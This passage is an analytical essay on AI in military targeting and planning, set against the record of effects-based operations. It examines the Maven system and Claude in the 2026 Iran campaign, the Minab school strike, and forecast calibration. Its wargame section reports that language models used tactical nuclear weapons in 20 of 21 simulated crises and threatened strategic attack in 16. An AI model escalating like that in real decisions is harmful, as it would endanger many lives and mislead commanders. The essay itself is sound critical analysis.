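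The data about war are also scarce and skewed. Historians can supply millions of news reports, but Probasco and colleagues estimate that they can supply hundreds of examples of uprisings at most. Enemies hide their rarest capabilities and plant false evidence, and a single very active sensor can make one district look more important than the rest. Simulated data help with missiles and ships, whose behaviour engineers can test, but a simulation of a cabinet's decisions only reflects its designers' assumptions.

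A model may also fail when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues point out that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. This is a particular problem for effects-based planning, because the attacker is trying to change how the enemy behaves. If a strike works as intended, past data may be a poor guide to what the enemy will do next.

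Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. After enough flips of a fair coin, an observer can be sure that the chance of heads is 50 per cent and still not know how the next flip will land. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next action to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. This is harder than predicting a coin flip because an opponent who works out the guess can choose the move that beats it.

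Knowing when to trust the output is a separate problem. *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), starts with software that identifies tanks in images. Operators can look at the images themselves, count the errors and learn how far to rely on the software. They cannot do this with a plan, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the software was reliable, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

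Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find, while more data may not resolve a mystery, such as an enemy's intentions. Mattis draws a similar distinction between closed and complex systems, but this one applies to questions instead of whole systems. In the same war, planners can face a puzzle, such as whether a substation feeds a command post, and a mystery, such as whether the general inside will obey an order to surrender.

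Officers' experience is an imperfect substitute for a track record. Pfaff recalls General Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War, in which Grant left his supply lines behind and crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat. The plan went against accepted principles, and his subordinate William Sherman did not see what Grant saw, but it worked. A staff that rejects whatever looks wrong to experienced officers would have rejected Grant's plan, but a staff that accepts surprising plans because they might be brilliant could not recognise the bad ones. Pfaff proposes judging the people, data and software together by how well they fit their environment, including whether they help staff understand the battlefield and form plausible hypotheses, and whether they improve with feedback. These are sensible tests of a planning process, but a commander could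 not use them to decide whether to believe a particular forecast.

AI may also strengthen habits that planners already have. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026) describes an Anglo-American tradition in which staffs break an enemy down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities to find the decisive point to attack. John Warden's approach to bombing Iraq in 1991 belongs to this tradition. The German tradition relies more on a commander's judgement in the moment, and the Soviet one relied more on sustained pressure across the enemy's whole depth. Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach planning at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, expect AI to reinforce the Anglo-American tradition and make the others less visible, because pattern recognition, network mapping and predictive models suit it best. Planners could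 then find nodes that look decisive in their own analysis but matter little in the enemy's system.

Sookermany and Slensvik draw their evidence from the classroom. Student teams who followed the standard procedure often converged quickly on similar analyses, while several teams who spent longer on what sustained the enemy, or on how its leaders saw risk, reached very different conclusions. This shows that a template can narrow people's thinking. Sookermany and Slensvik do not report a comparison between teams with and without AI, or evidence that the different conclusions were better. Their warning is about systems built around a single planning logic, and designers could instead build software that prompts a staff to try another approach.

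In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) make the more sweeping criticism that Western forces increasingly fight a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy", which they assemble mainly from what sensors can detect. This representation shows where the enemy fights, but not why. During the Vietnam War, US forces used sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply columns, but the enemy easily fooled the sensors. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Americans and their allies sent out Human Terrain Teams to gather cultural knowledge, but commanders set much of this work aside as the wars came to depend on remote surveillance and targeting.

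That history suggests an institution can have the missing knowledge and still not use it, because the knowledge does not fit the format in which the institution makes decisions. JFCOM at least tried to include politics and society in its database. A modern system that selects targets from drone video and radio signals could contain less about an enemy's motives than operational net assessment did. The criticism applies less to language models, which can read speeches, intercepted messages and interrogation reports. These sources may be misleading, but they contain evidence about why people fight.

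### How far the replies succeed

Supporters of AI can reply that it learns from data, whereas JFCOM's analysts drew each link by judgement. Pfaff mentions AlphaGo, a program that used trial and reward to discover strategies in the board game Go that it had not seen in human play. Mattis objected that EBO needs more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can obtain. Learning of this kind partly addresses his objection, because software can find patterns in existing records that analysts would miss, but it cannot supply records that do not exist. A program also cannot practise on war as AlphaGo practised on Go, because nobody can rerun a government's decision to surrender.

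AI can also update its assessments quickly. Pfaff imagines a system that flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. They set the software to look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and it revises its assessment as reports come in. A staff working this way does not need to be right at the start, which largely answers Mattis's objection about predictability and helps address his complaint that EBO failed to give timely direction.

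Updating works well with the short steps that Kott and Morse recommended, but it helps much less with a single irreversible act. If an air strike kills a head of government, the attacker may learn within days that the successor is more hostile, but by then the information is of little use for that decision. Mattis's objection about leaders' reactions therefore still applies where a mistake would be most serious.

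A third reply addresses his central argument. Reed (2023) argues in *Uncertainty Quantification* that military AI can measure its own uncertainty and attach it to its output. A system that gives a 20 per cent chance of surrender does not assume that war is predictable. In the power-grid example, an accurate estimate of 20 per cent for the last step would be more useful than perfect knowledge of the substations, because it might lead the commander to try something else.

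It is hard to know whether the 0.2 is accurate. If a system makes hundreds of forecasts that enemy batteries will move within a day, its operators can check whether the ones it rated at 70 per cent came true about 70 per cent of the time. Pfaff's doubts about past reliability are too strong for frequent, checkable forecasts like these, but they are justified for surrenders, coups and decisions to escalate, which are rare and differ from one another. Operators cannot infer from accurate battery forecasts that the same system's probability for a surrender is also accurate. Pfaff warns that staffs may in any case treat a probability as a certainty.

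AI can also compare far more possibilities than people can. Gallitelli criticizes COA-GPT but credits it with producing dozens of courses of action in seconds, while a staff usually has time for two or three. Planners could use the same ability to list many possible enemy reactions to an attack, much as Davis and Dick recommended. This partly answers the objection that EBO discounts imagination, since the list may include moves the staff had not considered.

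But someone still has to decide which plans are good. COA-GPT awards ten points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key terrain and deducts ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. It also counts casualties on both sides. Gallitelli notes that it has no measure of the enemy's will, civilian opinion or long-term consequences, so ranking dozens of plans on that scale will leave these factors out of every score. The list of reactions may also be too conventional. *Beyond Linear Planning* proposes using several AI agents to get planners away from linear methods, and cites Russia's use of unmarked soldiers to seize Crimea as an operation that changed people's ideas of what was possible. A system that learns from past operations may be least able to suggest moves of that kind.

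The last reply is that AI can measure effects better, even where it cannot predict them. DeWees (2018) argues in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* that people judge effects badly because they replace a hard question with easier ones. They see the effect they wanted, imagine a single stereotyped enemy, and notice only what happens near the attack and soon after it. They also tend to overestimate how much fear an attack will cause and underestimate the anger, which matters because frightened people are more likely to stop fighting and angry people are more likely to seek revenge. DeWees, then a US Air Force captain, proposed using algorithms trained to detect emotions in text, faces and voices, and to follow those emotions over days and weeks across the area where news of an attack spreads.

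This approach accounts for the passion and willpower that Mattis said EBO discounted, and it would strengthen the periodic assessment he wanted to keep. However, knowing how people feel may not show what their side will decide. The people whose voices an army intercepts may not be the ones who decide whether to go on fighting, and an angry leader may still negotiate. DeWees acknowledges that algorithms trained only on American successes would give biased answers. According to Just Security, the Air Force manual states that directly measuring an attack's indirect effects "may not be possible".

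None of these replies does much to answer Mattis's objections to EBO's effect on command. Software may let a headquarters manage with fewer specialists, which would answer part of his complaint that the method was over-engineered. But when all the data flow into one shared picture, senior commanders can see more of the battle and may be tempted to direct more of it. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde add that a target produced by such a system reaches its users without context. A unit that doesn't know why a target was chosen lacks the intent on which mission command depends.

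## Does the record of AI in targeting and planning bear the warning out?

The record so far bears the warning out only partly. Military staffs use AI to find and rank targets, draft courses of action, and predict how an enemy will respond, and each use needs separate evidence. AI has made finding and ranking targets much faster. There is less evidence about drafting courses of action, and least about predicting enemy responses, which the warning is mainly about. The US air campaign against Iran in 2026 combined heavy use of AI with disappointing political results, but the public evidence suggests that the choice of strategy was to blame more than any AI forecast.

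### Finding and ranking targets

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, to help find and rank targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version already drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with a yellow box, and an analyst checks them. When the user picks a target, the software uses constraints such as time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same system.

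During the campaign, Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Language models in Maven summarise documents, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. That use comes closest to EBO, but CSIS gives no example of it from the war.

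*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. How much of this pace came from AI is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces managed anything near half the pace in 2003, Maven cannot have raised the limit tenfold. The pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets analysts had already listed. Officials told Breaking Defense that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*), which shows how much they used the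 software but not how much it helped.

The best evidence of efficiency comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), 20 people were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. CSIS says the comparison comes from exercises, in which the small team matched the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets. A real war would be harder, but even a much smaller saving would matter. The saving clearly came from data collection, which used to take up 97 per cent of staffs' time and left only 3 per cent for analysis, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven.

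The evidence on accuracy is older and less favourable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do better, and the Pentagon can at least count misidentifications.

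### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation. It had been inside the compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

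Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had either missed the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database. Albergotti thought AI might even have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

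In September, Bloomberg cited officials who said an unpublished Pentagon inquiry had found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Some analysts had noticed changes there, but nobody had added them to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also mentions an analyst's note that was missed and systems that did not exchange data. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late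 October.

These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and Maven could then have recommended the site because the database still listed it as military. In that case, AI would not have created the error but could have quickly passed it on, and Lawfare warns that AI can repeat such mistakes on a much larger scale.

John Arquilla, a defence analyst, puts more weight on haste. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Noema, August 2026), he blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo and calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to consider each one. This average is misleading because many reviewers can work at once. Albergotti's sources also say that reviewers check planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but a second check against the same outdated record would not have helped much. More broadly, witnesses told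 Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Minab was probably a targeting error rather than a failed prediction of effects. Whether the building was a school had a definite answer before the launch, and satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances. Better records, connected databases and software that compares old and new images could all prevent a similar mistake. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

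None of this would have helped with another strike at the start of the war, the one that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The attackers identified their target correctly, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him, and Just Security describes Mojtaba as at least as hardline and the Revolutionary Guard as possibly stronger than before. A perfect system for identifying targets would have confirmed the target without predicting these results.

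In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) finds a similar division in British targeting doctrine. A legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Even a lawful strike on the right person may split a coalition or anger a country whose support is needed for a settlement. EBO was mainly concerned with the policy adviser's question, while Maven's best results are in finding the target.

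### Drafting plans

Common Dreams reports that in a US Air Force targeting exercise in January, an AI system was over 100 times faster than people and scored 97 per cent for "tactical viability", against 48 per cent for the humans. This would be a clear advance on CADET, which only matched human staffs. But the figures come second-hand from an opinion article, and a tactically viable plan can still be based on a wrong idea of how the enemy will react.

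The Pentagon is adopting these models faster than it is learning to test them. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry point out that a presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but assigned no office or money to ensure it. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too readily to fluent recommendations with exact coordinates, or will stop using a system whose faults nobody has identified.

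AI may help planners most in managing their own side. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two possible uses, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and preparing the daily schedule of air missions, a process that takes 72 hours. They think AI could bring savings comparable to those in the targeting cell, but the tools they describe do not yet exist. Writing the software would be easier than getting the data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon already uses Maven for logistics, readiness, supply-chain and budget data. Arquilla, who harshly criticizes AI-aided bombing, praises AI that predicts when aircraft will need repairs.

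The warning from EBO has little force when AI is used to forecast an artillery battery's ammunition needs. The battery has no reason to hide its stocks from its own headquarters, and if a forecast is wrong, the staff will find out within days and can correct the model. The enemy still affects how much the battery fires, but the plan does not depend on changing anyone's mind.

### What the campaign against Iran achieved

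American leaders described the aims of the war against Iran in several ways. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and ensure that it never had nuclear weapons. The full mission statement is classified, and Central Command said it kept adjusting the mission after the war began. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) lists wider goals that officials stated during the fighting, including an end to Iran's support for armed groups abroad, conditions for regime change and "unconditional surrender".

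Arquilla concludes that strategic air power, "even AI-aided, failed yet again". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives the strongest contrary assessment. In remarks quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury*, he said the president had set three military objectives: destroying Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. He said his forces achieved all three in 38 days. The French research institute Ifri assessed a broader list of five declared objectives and reached a mixed verdict.

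| Aim | Caine | Ifri |
|---|---|---|
| Change the regime | Not among his three objectives | Failed |
| Dismantle the nuclear programme | Not among his three objectives | Partial success, with 440 kg of highly enriched uranium still hidden |
| Destroy ballistic missile capabilities | Achieved | Partial success |
| Destroy the navy | Achieved | Largely achieved |
| Disrupt allied armed groups abroad | Not among his three objectives | Failed |

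Much of the disagreement is about which aims count. Caine has a fair case that commanders should answer for the tasks they were given, and the damage to Iran's navy was real. But he also said that destroying the defence industry was meant to stop Iran from rebuilding its ability to project power beyond its borders. Iran kept threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, so it had not lost that ability.

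As early as March, Pandey (2026), a retired Indian general, supported the favourable view in *Operation Epic Fury Already a Success*, arguing that the campaign had achieved a significant part of its aims. But Pandey doubted that the attackers could achieve all their public aims without ground troops, and urged them to stop before they overreached.

Later events contradicted the optimists. In April, The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) announced that the United States had met its objectives and that Iran had agreed to reopen the strait. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but by the end of that month the talks were at a stalemate and hostilities continued. In late September, negotiators were still discussing a phased deal, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). The strait had been open when the bombing began, but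 on 4 October Iran said it would stay closed until the other side met seven conditions, according to The National's *Iran says Strait of Hormuz will not reopen* (2026).

### Why the campaign fell short

Arquilla blames a belief, dating to General Billy Mitchell in the 1920s, that a country can win by bombing the enemy's homeland. He says Air Force generals and others at the Pentagon have told him they hope AI will provide a "magic solution" to the poor record of such bombing. This supports part of the warning, because it suggests that better targeting encouraged hopes that the enemy would surrender. But hoping for a result is different from trusting a model's prediction of it. Earlier air campaigns without AI had also disappointed their planners, so Arquilla's evidence shows at most that AI did not make the strategy work. The Stimson Center calls the failure to obtain unconditional surrender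 one of the most "easily predictable outcomes in military history", and on that view too, AI explains little of the failure.

Maximilian Bremer, a retired Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco, a defence analyst, put more blame on the plan. They argue in *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that the United States fought two air wars and prepared for only one. Above 20,000 feet, American aircraft struck almost as they wished. Closer to the surface, Iran used cheap drones and missiles to make the strait too dangerous for shipping. Insurance for the passage effectively collapsed, and hundreds of ships were stuck in the Gulf. Threats to American bases had also pushed aircraft and carriers too far back to patrol the strait closely. They say the United States had a detailed plan for destroying targets but "no serious plan" for this disruption.

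Iran's approach was not hard to imagine. Its allies in Yemen had used similar methods against ships in the Red Sea. In a discussion recorded in CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, said Iran had decided from the beginning not to fight a conventional war. According to Just Security, US military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political leaders "rejected the premise".

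This is the most important evidence about the cause of the shortfall, though Just Security gives it only a sentence. If it is right, people made a useful forecast of the enemy's response and their superiors ignored it. A better model might have produced the same forecast and been ignored too. The episode also counts against Mattis's strongest claim about prediction, because planners could see that closing the strait was one of Iran's likelier and more damaging options, and plan for it, without knowing exactly what Iran would do.

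The campaign was in some ways less effects-based than its doctrine required. Just Security reports that planners tied their early targets to identifiable effects, but that the emphasis later moved towards wearing down Iranian forces. Fast targeting software could encourage this shift, because it produces more targets to strike and count while the effect on the enemy government remains uncertain, though there is no direct evidence that Maven did so. Defense One reports that the war showed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a "90-day picture", which suggests that its planning tools had not kept up with its targeting tools.

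The plans are secret, so a mistaken AI forecast may still have played some part. Central Command could have asked a language model how Iran would react to Khamenei's death and received a reassuring answer. But public accounts, such as Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), describe Maven's role mainly in terms of targets and weapons. The war is therefore good evidence that striking targets successfully may not produce political success, but weak evidence that AI made planners overconfident in their predictions.

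### Language models in simulated crises

Wargames test more directly how AI handles an opponent's choices. Arquilla reports that Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, ran 21 simulated crises with the language models Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 16. Arquilla concludes that AI has no moral horror of nuclear war.

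The result could also come from the scenarios, or from the models treating the crises as a game. Arquilla gives no comparison with human players in the same crises, so the figures do not show how far the models differ from people. A staff still has reason to be careful about using a language model to play the enemy. Real governments have lived through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. A model that escalates this often may make an enemy look more reckless than it is, and a commander who believed it might strike first. Mattis feared a different error in EBO, where planners expected the enemy to give way.

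AI did well in another game that Arquilla describes, at Fort Benning in 2019. A small defending force that used AI to manage all its surveillance and reconnaissance beat a much larger attacking force whose human commanders managed theirs. The result supports the case for AI that finds and tracks forces in battle, but the game did little to test whether AI can foresee a government's decisions.

Forecasts of ordinary political events would be easier to score, but they would not fully test a model for this work either. A planner needs to know what an enemy will do if its leader dies and what it will do if he lives, but can observe only one of these outcomes. Analysts can now check forecasts that Iran would close the strait after the attack that killed Khamenei, but not whether it would have done so if he had survived the bombing.
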